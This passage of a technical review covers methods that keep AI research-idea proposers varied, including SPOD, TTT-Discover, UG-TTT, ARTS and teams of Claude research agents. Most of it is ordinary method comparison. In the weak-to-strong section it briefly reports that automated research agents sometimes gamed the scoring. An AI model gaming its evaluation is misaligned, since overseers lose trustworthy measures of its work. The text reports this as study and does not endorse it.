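| Extra advantage for uncertain tokens | −15.3% | 54.1% | 32.2% | 80.0% |
| DAPO | −18.0% | 60.3% | 28.7% | 73.0% |
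| STEER | −17.7% | 61.2% | 28.7% | 73.0% |
| CISPO | −21.9% | 63.5% | 25.2% | 73.9% |
| SPOD | −19.1% | 35.5% | 40.0% | 87.0% |

Token entropy is a poor guide to variety among research ideas. SPOD lost more than twice as much token entropy as GRPO, but it was the only method that left the proposer with more varied families of research ideas than fine-tuning alone did.

The table is weaker evidence that preserving token entropy would not help, because none of the token-level methods preserved it. Even the entropy bonus ended with less token entropy than plain GRPO, so a stronger bonus might have given a different result. STEER was also outside its original setting, since Hao and colleagues had studied only tasks with verifiable rewards.

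Fine-tuning alone produced a top idea from the right family about as often as SPOD did, so for the top idea, SPOD mainly avoided the damage that GRPO caused. SPOD's benefit was clearer across all eight ideas. Compared with the best token-level method, SPOD's gains in family variety were statistically significant, but its lead for the top idea was not.

Naming the right family is also much easier than having a good idea. In one test case, the accepted change saved 4.1 minutes by adding weight decay, a standard optimizer technique. SPOD's top idea counted as correct because it concerned the optimizer, but it proposed single-step gradient descent with larger steps and batches. In another case, GRPO's eight attention ideas counted as correct because the accepted change happened to involve attention.

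The amount of narrowing differed greatly between the three data sources. The table gives the most common family's share in one run of each method.

| Data | Model size (parameters) | Training examples | Fine-tuning only | GRPO | Entropy bonus | SPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT contest | 0.5 billion | 79 | 41.5% | 62.1% | 64.3% | 33.5% |
| Recommender system | 8 billion | 54,710 | 42.0% | 50.0% | 42.8% | 34.1% |
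| Rust compiler | 1.7 billion | 1,414 | 23.3% | 26.2% | 25.9% | 20.1% |

The largest effects come from the smallest model and the smallest dataset. On the recommender data, the entropy bonus kept the share close to its starting level, but the eight ideas then included the right family in only 86% of cases, compared with 95% for GRPO and 97% for SPOD. Token-level remedies can therefore preserve some variety among families, but they did so unreliably.

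### Which parts of SPOD matter

The researchers added SPOD's three parts to GRPO one at a time on the nanoGPT data. With family tags alone, the most common family still accounted for 64% of the ideas. Adding the reward correction lowered this to 39%, and adding the exemption for each family's best idea lowered it to 34%. The exemption also raised the share of cases where at least one of the eight ideas was from the right family from 83% to 91%, but that is a difference of two cases out of the 23 labelled.

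Another test shows that SPOD does more than penalise repetition. When the researchers gave every family the same φ, so that all ideas except each family's best lost the same amount, the most common family still made up 56% of the ideas. Shuffling the φ values among families removed the benefit entirely. Keeping only their signs worked fairly well, with the most common family's share at 42%, so SPOD mainly needs information about which families usually score above average.

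### A 30-round replay

Narrowing may do little harm in one round but more over many rounds. To test this, the researchers sorted the contest's past improvements within each family from largest gain to smallest. In each of 30 simulated rounds, they drew a family at random, weighted by the trained proposer's measured shares, and counted the next unused gain from that family.

SPOD accumulated 246.5 points and GRPO 197.2. On average, GRPO spent nearly nine of the 30 rounds on families that had no gains left. When the researchers switched to a different set of improvements after round 15, the totals were 218.1 for SPOD and 171.6 for GRPO.

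The rules of this replay favour any proposer that spreads its choices. Suppose two families each hold gains of 10, 5 and 1. Six rounds split equally between them earn 32 points, compared with 16 if all six go to one family. A proposer that chose families at random would be a useful baseline, because it would get much of this benefit without learning anything.

The replay also relies on improvements that people had already found, so it assumes that every family contains some. It ignores the text of each idea, so a proposer that draws the optimizer family is credited with a real past gain even if its own optimizer ideas are useless. In a new field, a neglected family might contain nothing of value, or nothing that the proposer could find. The replay also keeps each proposer's shares fixed, whereas a real system could retrain after a family stopped producing gains.

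The contest's history somewhat supports keeping several families available. According to METR, changes to the architecture dominated the early records, attention and parallel computing became more prominent in the middle, and optimizers and low-level code did so later. A proposer fixed on attention would have missed many of the later gains. But the most productive family changed over time, while SPOD calculates its corrections from a fixed reference set. METR also warns that the records include only ideas that worked, so they can't be used to work out how many attempts each family needed.

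### Results in a production system

The strongest evidence that these proposals work comes from the recommender system, where a coding agent implemented them and the researchers ran the resulting code. An idea counted as successful if it reduced the model's loss.

| Source of ideas | Top idea succeeds | At least one of the top three succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 32% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 31% | 46% |
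| Claude Opus 4.8 | 26% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22% | 29% |
| REI without SPOD | 68% | 79% |
| REI with SPOD | 69% | 83% |

An eight-billion-parameter model trained on the company's history far outperformed much larger general models. SPOD contributed little to that lead, adding one percentage point for the top idea and four points when the system could try three. The larger gain with three tries fits SPOD's purpose of keeping alternatives available.

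The researchers also ran REI for 20 consecutive rounds over two weeks. Hitrate@200, which measures how often the item a user wanted appears among 200 recommendations, rose 23.6% over the starting system. SPOD added another 4.2%. In a final test on live traffic, the resulting system increased the value of goods sold by 4.86% and advertising revenue by 1.82%. That test compared the whole system with a control group, so it does not isolate SPOD's contribution.

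All these results come from one company's recommender system, whose engineers had left tens of thousands of labelled examples. Counting immediate reductions in loss may also miss ideas whose benefits come later. *REI* gives the example of modelling a user's several interests separately, which may help less at first than adjusting the loss function but more over repeated rounds.

### The need for a list of families

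Someone has to define the families before SPOD can correct their rewards, but the definitions can be rough. On the nanoGPT data, SPOD worked about as well with two, three or eight families as with five, and it kept most of its benefit when 30% of the labels were wrong. With 184 families it did no better than GRPO, because the correction was spread across too many families.

A list drawn from past work may still leave out new kinds of ideas. One of the records that METR describes came partly from an AI agent's suggestion to train on short sequences first, which changes the order of the training data and doesn't clearly fit any of the five families. A broad family can also hide a loss of variety within it. Muon, an optimizer invented during the contest and later used in much larger models, belongs to the same family as a small change to the learning rate, so a proposer could cover all five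 families with one routine idea from each.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, use a second language model instead of a fixed list to group the answers to each problem by strategy. For a quadratic equation, two answers that use the standard formula go in one group, and an answer that factorises the equation goes in another. They then divide each answer's GRPO advantage by fᵅ, where f is the size of its group and α, between zero and one, sets the strength of the adjustment. When α is 1, a correct answer that shares its strategy with three others keeps a quarter of its advantage, while a correct answer with a unique strategy keeps all of it.

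In tests on mathematics, physics and medicine, this method generally matched or improved on GRPO, most clearly when the model could make many attempts. It would need to be changed for research ideas, because it applies the same division to negative advantages. A failed idea therefore gets the full penalty if its strategy is unique, but a smaller one if its strategy is common. If most first attempts at a new approach fail, the method would discourage new approaches, which it is meant to protect.

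Novelty can also be part of the reward. Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, used GRPO to train a model to write long-term research proposals. One third of the reward measured distance from earlier work, and the rest measured feasibility and relevance. The effective number of research approaches, out of seven types, rose from 5.2 for the untrained model to 6.6 for the trained one. The trained model could also search the literature and simulate debates, so the reward was not the only difference. Kargupta and colleagues measured variety across many research problems, so repeated proposals for a single problem could still resemble one another.

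## Training on one open problem for the best result

When Si and colleagues trained a proposer on average reward, the average rose but the best result did not. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained for the best result instead. Their method, TTT-Discover, trains a language model on a single open problem and returns the best solution from the whole run. Nobody uses the model afterwards, so it doesn't matter if most of its attempts are poor.

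A standard run has 50 training steps. At each step, the model writes 512 programs, in eight groups of 64, and an automatic check scores them. Every program in a group starts from the same earlier solution. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and a run cost about $500.

### Why average reward favours safe results

One task was to write fast GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. The reward was proportional to one divided by the running time. If the best known kernel takes 2,000 microseconds, writing one that takes 1,900 might require a breakthrough but would increase the reward by only 5%.

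Suppose a model can follow one of two strategies. The safe one always produces a kernel that runs in 2,000 microseconds and earns a reward of 1. The risky one produces a 1,900-microsecond kernel one time in ten and a broken program otherwise, so its average reward is about 0.105. Training on average reward therefore moves the model towards the safe strategy, which will never beat the record. With 64 attempts, the risky strategy would have a 99.9% chance of beating the record at least once.

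### The entropic objective

TTT-Discover replaces the average reward with

J = log E[exp(βR)],

where R is the reward, E is the average over the model's outputs, and β sets how strongly the objective favours high rewards. When β is close to zero, training on J is much like training on average reward. As β grows, only the best outputs count. In the kernel example, J prefers the risky strategy once β exceeds about 44. Pass@k objectives, which an earlier section covers, have a similar effect when answers are simply right or wrong.

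The gradient of J gives each output the weight

w = exp(βR) / E[exp(βR)],

and its advantage is w − 1. The table compares this with subtracting the average reward, for a group of four outputs.

| Reward | Reward minus average | Entropic, β = 2 | Entropic, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8 | −0.85 | −1.00 |
| 1 | +0.2 | +0.10 | −0.57 |
| 1 | +0.2 | +0.10 | −0.57 |
| 1.2 | +0.4 | +0.65 | +2.15 |

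With the average as the baseline, training reinforces the two safe results, and together they get as much reinforcement as the best one. At β = 10, training makes them less likely and reinforces only the best. (TTT-Discover's code compares each output with the average of the others, which makes the top advantage larger but leaves the signs in this example unchanged.)

### Choosing β and limiting drift

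A fixed β stops working as progress slows. Suppose the same four outputs have rewards a hundred times closer together, at 1, 1.01, 1.01 and 1.012. At β = 10, their advantages are −0.08, +0.02, +0.02 and +0.04. These are small, and the safe results have positive advantages again. A β large enough for this stage could make training unstable earlier, when a single lucky result may score far above the rest.

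TTT-Discover therefore sets β separately for each group, raising it until the KL divergence between the weights and equal weighting reaches log 2. At that point the weights have the same entropy as equal weights on half the group. This gives a β of about 9.6 for the rewards in the table and about 960 for the compressed ones, with identical advantages. The rule also limits the influence of outliers. If one output in a group of 64 is far better than the other 63, which have equal rewards, it gets at most about 31% of the total weight.

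The rule works less well when most outputs fail. Suppose 40 of 64 outputs score 0, 23 score 1 and one scores 1.05. Separating the failures from the rest uses up the whole allowance, so β stops at about 3.1. The outputs that score 1 then have advantages of about +1.5 and the best has about +2.0, so training again mostly rewards programs for running at all. Si and colleagues' proposer had a similar incentive.

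TTT-Discover also uses a KL penalty to limit drift from the original model. It subtracts λ · log(π/π₀) from the advantage, where π is the output's current probability and π₀ is its probability under the original model. Training therefore reinforces an output less if it has already made that output much more likely. λ was 0.1 for most tasks and 0.01 for programming contests.

### Choosing which earlier solution to extend

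TTT-Discover keeps an archive of solutions and chooses which ones to extend with a rule modelled on AlphaZero's PUCT. The score of solution s is

Q(s) + c · D · P(s) · √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s)).

Q(s) is the best reward among the solutions generated directly from s, or the reward of s itself if the program has not yet extended s. P(s) is larger for solutions that rank higher in the archive. n(s) is the number of times the program has extended s or one of its descendants, and T is the total number of extensions. D is the gap between the highest and lowest rewards in the archive, and c is 1.

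Q here is the best result reached from a starting point, whereas AlphaZero's Q is the average value of a move. A starting point that leads to 63 failures and one record therefore gets a high Q. The prior comes from a ranking instead of a network. Extending a solution also lowers the bonus of all its ancestors, and the program never picks a solution and one of its descendants for the same batch. Both rules spread the search over different lines of work.

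The bonus for untried options also behaves differently than in a game, where an untried move's bonus keeps growing as the search continues because the number of legal moves is fixed. Here the archive grows during the search, which shrinks each solution's P(s). If every extension adds two solutions, the largest bonus an untried solution can have falls from about a third of D after the first step to 5% of D by the last, so the search becomes greedier over the run.

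The archive keeps only the two best of the 64 solutions from each starting point. It will usually discard a new approach that scores poorly in its first version, even if later versions would have been excellent.

### What TTT-Discover found

In mathematics, the clearest result was on Erdős's minimum overlap problem. For any split of the whole numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size, we can count the pairs, one number from each set, that have a given difference. The aim is to find a split that keeps the largest of these counts as small as possible. TTT-Discover lowered the best known upper bound on the limiting constant from 0.380924 to 0.380876, an improvement 16 times as large as the previous one. Sampling 25,600 independent solutions from the same model, without training, also beat the old record, reaching 0.380906.

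TTT-Discover also improved the bound for one of two autocorrelation inequalities, where the task is to bound a constant by constructing a suitable function. It fell short of the record for the other and matched the best known results for packing circles into a square.

Its kernel for TriMul, an operation used in protein-structure prediction, took 1,161 microseconds on an H100 processor, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. On a second kernel task, it did not beat the best human. Its programs would have won two past programming contests, though in one it started from another AI system's program and the margin was very small. It also set a record on a benchmark for removing noise from single-cell gene data, but an evolutionary search with the same frozen model came close.

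### Training and reuse in the kernel task

Yuksekgonul and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time on the TriMul task, with the same number of samples in every run. Their timings differ slightly from the official contest's.

| Training | Choice of starting solution | Best running time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic, adaptive β | PUCT | 1,203 |
| Entropic, β fixed at 2 | PUCT | 1,484 |
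| Average reward | PUCT | 1,986 |
| None | PUCT | 2,061 |
| Entropic, adaptive β | ε-greedy | 1,329 |
| Entropic, adaptive β | No reuse | 5,274 |
| Average reward | No reuse | 5,329 |
| None | No reuse | 5,352 |

Reusing earlier solutions had the largest effect. It cut the best time by 61% even without training, while training without reuse cut it by less than 2%. When combined with reuse, entropic training cut the time by a further 42%, but training on average reward cut it by only 4%. The exact reuse rule mattered less. The simpler ε-greedy rule, which usually extends the best solution and sometimes picks one at random, still beat the best human kernel.

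This is one task, with one result per setting, and the best of 25,600 samples depends partly on luck. Yuksekgonul and colleagues kept the other settings fixed and say that further tuning might help the reduced versions. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) gives some support to the poor result for training without reuse. It reports that plain GRPO on individual code-generation tasks, without reuse or the entropic objective, worked best after one or two steps, after which the policy became too narrow. Those tasks gave frequent partial rewards, and the runs used only 320 rollouts.

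Results in mathematics make the case for training look weaker. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, ran TTT-Discover's search with frozen weights. They also tested a version in which the frozen model keeps written notes on how to avoid coding errors and on ideas that had improved a score. The table combines their results with those of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, all for gpt-oss-120b.

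| Method | Erdős overlap (lower is better) | First inequality (lower is better) | Second inequality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,600 independent samples | 0.380906 | 1.51004 | 0.9344 |
| Reuse, frozen model | 0.380945 | 1.50597 | 0.9537 |
| Reuse and training | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 |
| Reuse and written notes, frozen model | 0.380862 | 1.50275 | 0.9608 |

On both inequalities, reuse again contributed more than training. On the overlap problem, reuse alone did slightly worse than independent sampling. On all three problems, written notes gave better results than training, and in Liu and colleagues' comparison they used about 83% to 85% less computation. Liu and colleagues took the training figures from the original paper instead of repeating those runs, so small differences may be noise. Still, much of what training adds may be knowledge that a frozen proposer could use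 just as well from the prompt.

### Rewarding disagreement between adapters

The kernel ablation measures running times but not variety. The entropic objective may even speed up the loss of variety, because at a high β it makes good outputs less likely when they fall short of the best. In the four-output example, two outputs have an advantage of −0.57. One could be a safe repetition and the other an early version of a better method, but training would make both less likely.

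In *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of narrowing in short TTT-Discover runs on four mathematical problems. They used a list of text patterns to sort the correct programs into method families. By the sixth and last epoch, one family made up 82% to 93% of these programs for each problem.

Their remedy, UG-TTT, trains five adapters instead of one. An adapter is a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen model. The adapters take turns writing programs, and training favours programs on which they disagree. The disagreement at each token is

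H(average of the five predictions) − average of the five H's,

where H is entropy. If all five adapters give two tokens a 50% chance each, both terms are one bit and the disagreement is zero, because the adapters agree that either token would do. If three are certain of one token and two are certain of the other, the disagreement is 0.97 bits. Entropy bonuses can't make this distinction, because a single model has high entropy in both situations. Riaz and colleagues interpret disagreement as a sign that the model has not yet learned enough about an option.

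Adapters agree on most tokens in a program, such as brackets and keywords, so each program's score is the average disagreement over the 7% of tokens where they disagree most. The method calculates how many standard deviations this score is from the group's average and adds a multiple of that number to the program's advantage. The multiple grows with β, up to a limit. At β = 10, a score one standard deviation above average raises the program's advantage by half the average size of the group's advantages.

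All five adapters learn from the same programs, so they tend to become identical. To counter this, the training loss also includes a term based on the nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values), which pushes the adapters to respond to different features of the input.

The table shows the best reward and the entropy of the method families in the last epoch. For the overlap problem and the first inequality, the reward is one divided by the bound, so a higher reward is better throughout.

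| Problem | Best reward, TTT-Discover | Best reward, UG-TTT | Family entropy, TTT-Discover (bits) | Family entropy, UG-TTT (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First inequality | 0.6381 | 0.6406 | 0.70 | 1.71 |
| Second inequality | 0.8532 | 0.8563 | 0.50 | 1.12 |
| Packing 26 circles | 2.6302 | 2.6359 | 0.70 | 1.23 |
| Erdős overlap | 2.6174 | 2.6167 | 0.67 | 1.62 |

On the second inequality, 13 of UG-TTT's 30 best programs used either differential evolution, a standard optimisation routine, or a gradient-based method, and none of the baseline's did. The extra variety therefore included useful methods. On the overlap problem, family entropy more than doubled, but the best result did not improve.

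These experiments were very small, with one run per method and 384 rollouts per run instead of 25,600. On the first inequality, UG-TTT's reward corresponds to a bound of about 1.561, while Yuksekgonul and colleagues reached 1.505 with the same eight-billion-parameter model in a full run. UG-TTT's early lead may not last in longer runs. UG-TTT also cut some responses short when disagreement was low. Riaz and colleagues turned this feature off for the second inequality after it lowered the best reward to 0.8415, below the baseline.

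The only ablation, run on circle packing, removes the nuclear-norm term. Without it, disagreement fell to almost nothing and the best reward fell to 2.6302, the baseline's level. So the term is needed to keep the adapters different, but the ablation doesn't show that rewarding disagreement helps. Five distinct adapters would probably write more varied programs than one even without the bonus, and a run with the nuclear-norm term but no bonus would test this. The paper is also inconsistent about whether its baseline had one adapter or five.

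### Rewarding surprise

*CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a bonus for surprise and tests it in longer runs. A small network learns to predict how the language model's internal state will change after each token. A token receives a bonus when this prediction is unusually poor and the token was not the model's most likely choice. The weight of the bonus declines over the run.

Feng and colleagues ran each method three times and compared CURIO with the same training without the bonus. On average, CURIO did better on five of six mathematical problems, and it matched the best known result on circle packing. They also measured how much the text of the programs varied. On the overlap problem, the scores over four successive stages were 329, 402, 285 and 411 with the bonus, and 290, 323, 206 and 331 without it.

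Without the bonus, variety fell in the third stage but then recovered, so these runs don't show the steady collapse that Riaz and colleagues found. The two measures could still be consistent, because different code can implement the same method. *REI* found a similar gap in research ideas, whose wording stayed varied while the range of method families narrowed. Feng and colleagues caution that their measure does not establish variety of meaning.

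### Listing hypotheses and drawing one at random

*Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (Juneja, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies a different approach to machine-learning research, where a single test can take many minutes. Its system, ARTS, uses one model as a "scientist", which decides what to try, and another as an executor, which writes and runs the code. The experiments form a tree, each building on its parent's code. The scientist can read the code and logs of any earlier experiment before choosing which one to extend and how.

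If an experiment scores more than 20% below its parent, the scientist has to state whether the idea or the implementation was at fault. If it attributes the drop to the implementation, the next experiment must stay in the same area with corrected instructions. In one case, the scientist found from the log that a program had set aside no data for validation, and had this repaired instead of abandoning the idea. Si and colleagues' proposer received only a reward of zero for a failed idea, so it could not tell a bad idea from a bad implementation.

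ARTS also uses verbalised sampling. A model asked for its next idea usually gives the most likely one, often a small change to the learning rate. In ARTS, the scientist instead lists five different hypotheses with a probability for each, and a separate program draws one at random. The draw is external because a model choosing from its own list tends to pick the first item. An idea with a stated probability of 5% then has a real chance of being tried, whereas it might never appear if the model proposed one idea at a time. Unlike AlphaZero's root noise, the method does not need a complete list of options, but the scientist still has to think of an idea before it can be drawn.

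A random draw can also pass over a good idea. In one maze task, the agent saw only part of its surroundings and needed a memory. At three steps, the scientist suggested a network with memory, but the draw picked something simpler each time, so that run never tested it.

ARTS had the best score on 16 of 22 tasks with OpenAI's o3 as the scientist model. Juneja and colleagues also classified 111 experiments by hand and judged that 45% of those from ARTS opened a new direction, compared with 3% and 0% for two rival systems. But the rivals used Gemini 3 Flash both to choose ideas and to write code, so the choice of model may explain part of the difference. When Gemini 3 Flash replaced o3 as the scientist model in ARTS, performance on two hard tasks fell almost to the baseline.

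### Rewarding the top 30% of results

ARTS* trains the scientist during the search. The model is much smaller, with four billion parameters, and learns by GRPO in groups of eight. Each proposal receives one of four rewards:

| Result of the experiment | Reward |
|---|---|
| No valid score | −0.5 |
| Below the baseline | −0.2 |
| At least the baseline, but below the top 30% of results so far | 0 |
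| In the top 30% of results so far | 1 |

This reward favors risky ideas more than Si and colleagues' reward does. Suppose an idea either reaches the top 30% or fails to run. If it works more than a third of the time, it earns more on average than a harmless change that stays in the middle band. On Si and colleagues' pretraining task, the equivalent threshold was 96%, even for the best known idea. But a breakthrough earns no more than any other result in the top 30%. The scientist also chooses which experiment to extend, so it could earn the full reward by making small changes to the current best experiment.

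Training raised the small model's average score on 12 tasks from 0.72 to 1.01, on a scale where 0 is the baseline and 1 is the best human result. On the maze task, the trained model returned to networks with memory and slightly exceeded the best human score. Each run with training used 24 GPU-hours instead of 8.

Juneja and colleagues compared this reward with three alternatives on three tasks and report average scores of 1.03 for theirs and at most 0.29 for the others. But the scores listed for their reward almost exactly match those of the untrained o3 scientist elsewhere in the paper. The trained small model's own scores average about 0.76, which is still well ahead of the alternatives. One alternative rewarded only new records. With eight proposals per group, most groups would contain no record, and the model would learn nothing from them. TTT-Discover can concentrate on the best result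 partly because it has 64 attempts per group and a continuous score.

Juneja and colleagues report that training did not cause diversity collapse, and they credit verbalised sampling for this. Proposals covered 6 to 10 of 11 categories on each of the seven tasks they list. They give the entropy early and late in training for four tasks.

| Task | Early entropy | Late entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Blotto, a resource-allocation game | 1.47 | 1.52 |
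| Breakout, a video game | 1.66 | 1.70 |
| MountainCar, a control problem | 1.29 | 1.55 |
| Language modelling | 1.18 | 1.08 |

This is encouraging, but the keyword matching used to categorise proposals put 65% of the language-modelling ones under "other", so a collapse within that group would not show up. On two image-classification tasks, more than half the proposals concerned data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images).

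Verbalised sampling was ablated only in the untrained system. Removing it lowered the score from 0.81 to 0.51 on a task about classifying brain activity and from 0.89 to 0.61 on one about recognising historical Japanese characters. Verbalised sampling therefore helps a frozen scientist find better results, but nobody has trained ARTS* without it to see whether the proposals would narrow. The scientist is also prompted to try an unexplored kind of change whenever one kind makes up more than half of the attempts, and that instruction alone could account for much of the variety.

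## Research agents that narrow without retraining

Even without distillation, a proposer with frozen weights can come to repeat a few kinds of idea. Claude Sonnet, for example, relied on one early discovery for the rest of an evolutionary search. Experiments in 2026 measured this effect in teams of research agents and in loops that repeatedly edit training code.

### Nine agents on one problem

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model well when its only teacher is a weaker model that makes mistakes. This stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

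In the main task, a model compares two chat responses and picks the better one. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy).

The best accuracy is the student's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the best accuracy is 80%, a method that brings the student to 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

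Each agent proposed its own methods, ran its own experiments and could submit predictions for scoring an unlimited number of times. The agents shared findings on a forum and could download each other's code. Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000.

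### The same prompt or different directions

Each agent on the team that reached 0.97 had a different starting direction. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the experiment, describes these directions as deliberately vague. One agent's prompt suggested interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another's suggested reweighting the training data. For comparison, the researchers ran a second team of nine agents without assigned directions.

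Claude sorted every idea into one of eleven categories, such as self-training, data filtering, loss functions and "other". Wen and colleagues calculated the entropy of the categories across the agents at each step. If nine agents work in nine different categories, the entropy is 3.17 bits. If six work on self-training and three on ensembles, which combine several models, it is 0.92 bits.

The agents without directions soon concentrated on a few kinds of idea, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The agents with distinct directions stayed varied, improved faster and ended with a higher score. Narrowing slowed the team without directions, but Anthropic reports that it still reached almost three times the human PGR.

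Nine identical agents with the same prompt are like nine samples from one proposer. They mostly repeat the ideas it is most likely to propose, whereas a different prompt changes which ideas are likely. Several good ideas were available in this task. One successful method kept the half of the training examples whose labels best fitted the strong model's internal grouping of the data, and had a PGR of 0.75. Another trained first on the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them, and reached 0.68.

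The comparison has only one team in each condition. The confidence intervals for entropy come from resampling agents within a team, so they don't measure variation between teams. The directions may also have helped as hints, apart from any variety they created. Testing a team whose agents all received the same useful hint would separate the two effects.

Vague directions worked better than detailed ones. During development, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. The pool leaned heavily towards self-training, and the agents made much slower progress with it. More rounds of sampling and debate reduced but did not remove the imbalance. Many of the ideas also sounded reasonable but failed in practice, and agents committed to them had less freedom to change course after a bad early result.

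### Results outside the original task

The agents' methods transferred unevenly. Wen and colleagues took two methods from the chat task and applied them to judging mathematics and code, changing only the hyperparameters. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code, because it relied on the untrained student's predictions, which were poor there.

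The result was weaker in Anthropic's production system. The researchers applied one of the top methods to Claude Sonnet 4, and the score rose by half a percentage point, which was within the noise. They tried only one method, with a simple way of extracting the model's preferences, so a better implementation might raise the score more.

The original 0.97 probably also overestimates general performance. Because the agents could request unlimited scores on the test data, they could select methods that happened to suit it. Agents in this experiment and its follow-up also sometimes gamed the scoring.

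### Starting from human ideas

The follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), found no benefit from giving agents a starting idea. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that disguise harmful requests).

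Each run began with a survey of published methods. An agent then proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and posted the result to a shared leaderboard. The score was a geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve one of them scored zero overall.

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers. They started 30 runs from these ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two sets of runs performed about equally well.

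Another experiment on jailbreaks tested variety directly. Seven teams had no human idea, seven had one idea shared by all five agents, and seven had a different idea for each agent. The table shows the entropy of recent proposals over eight method families (maximum 3 bits).

| Team | Entropy at the start | Entropy in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| One shared idea | 1.5 bits | about 0.4 bits |
| Five different ideas | 1.9 bits | about 0.4 bits |

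An entropy of 1.9 bits corresponds to about 3.7 equally common families, and 0.4 bits to about 1.3. The extra variety from five different ideas disappeared within about 20 proposals. Teams without human ideas also ended near 0.4 bits and had the highest average score, though the difference was within the uncertainty.

### Why the two findings can both hold

In the April experiment, each agent received a broad area and developed its own ideas within it, while in August each received a detailed method and had to implement it faithfully before changing it. Specific ideas produced poor results in the April project, which suggests that this difference matters, although Claude wrote those ideas and people wrote the August methods.

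The August agents without human ideas also had more to work with, because they could read the same literature survey as the other teams, and it already described a range of methods. Adding an idea to a survey like this provides less new information than adding a direction to a prompt that has no survey or ideas.

The most important difference is that the April team with distinct directions stayed varied, while the August teams lost their extra variety almost at once. A varied start may therefore not be enough, but the August experiment couldn't test the value of variety that lasts. Its instructions let agents abandon a starting idea after a fair trial, and the leaderboard showed them what had worked for others. Nobody has established whether stronger instructions to stay in separate areas would have raised the score.

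The April effect may be smaller than it appears, since it comes from two teams, while the August jailbreak experiment had 21. The tasks and models also differed.

### When one kind of method is enough

Most of the August searches settled on a method that was already common in the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of proposals involved training the model on its own answers after filtering or altering them to be less sycophantic. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. The agents could still switch methods, and on jailbreaks and the tendency to hide uncertainty they moved from ordinary fine-tuning to preference optimisation once it gave better results.

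The agents produced useful results despite this concentration. For each of the ten behaviours, the top method also improved on the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never optimised for. If a published approach works well, refining it can be a better use of experiments than trying every alternative.

Chen and colleagues also plotted score against variety during each run. On average, the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of the run, when the methods were slightly more varied than later. This is weak evidence that variety helps, because even independent samples from a fixed distribution produce most of their records early, as each new record is harder to beat. On three of the ten behaviours, the agents kept exploring to the end.

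A better test is to make agents look elsewhere. In two further runs, a separate model rejected proposals that were too predictable from earlier research. On sycophancy, this filter raised the best benchmark score but gave worse results in an automated audit, where another model held conversations designed to provoke the behaviour. On power seeking, the benchmark score was about the same and the audit result was much better. The ordinary search had therefore missed at least one method that did better in the audit, which was outside the search loop, though one run per behaviour is too few to tell how often this happens.

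Repeating a whole run may also add little variety. In an open-ended project, researchers asked a team of Claude agents for evidence that Claude's opinions were influencing people who work on AI safety, then repeated the project with a different Claude model and a different number of agents. Both teams examined the same evaluation software and used Claude's share of its code contributions as their main evidence, although the researchers had not suggested it. When a separate project on hidden behaviours that survive further training was rerun, the agents again replaced a test that was too easy and tried similar solutions.

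### Code that keeps changing in the same way

Code-editing loops give a longer record of how narrowing develops. He et al. studied loops in which a language model proposes a change to a program, runs the new version and keeps the change if a score improves by more than the expected noise. Their main system followed autoresearch, a small program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed the changes, and each experiment ran for at most five minutes.

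They used four tasks: pretraining a small language model, teaching a model to follow instructions, training one to solve mathematics problems, and improving the prompt program of a model with frozen weights. The proposer's own weights stayed fixed in every task.

He and colleagues measured surface diversity by comparing the text of the 20 most recent accepted edits, and variety of purpose by grouping one-sentence descriptions of the edits by meaning. Over 500 iterations, surface diversity stayed almost flat, but the number of active groups fell by 50% to 70%. The earlier results on learning from code repositories showed a similar pattern, with method families disappearing while the wording stayed varied, but in that case reinforcement learning had changed the proposer.

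During roughly the first 50 iterations of pretraining, the accepted edits covered the optimizer, the architecture and the training data. By iteration 200, 74% of them changed either the learning-rate schedule or the settings of AdamW, a standard optimizer. One run lengthened the warm-up, the initial period of rising learning rates, from 200 steps to 240 at iteration 257, then shortened it to 220 at iteration 289.

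The narrowing appeared under more than one way of sorting edits. On the instruction task, entropy over nine categories fell from 1.76 to 1.18 nats between iterations 30 and 300, and from 1.72 to 1.21 when three people labelled a sample of the edits. Loops with GPT-5.2 and Llama-3.3-70B as proposers also narrowed, as did one built on a different code-editing agent. In a single run of 1,000 iterations, entropy fell further, to 0.94 nats.

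### Gains inside and outside the loop

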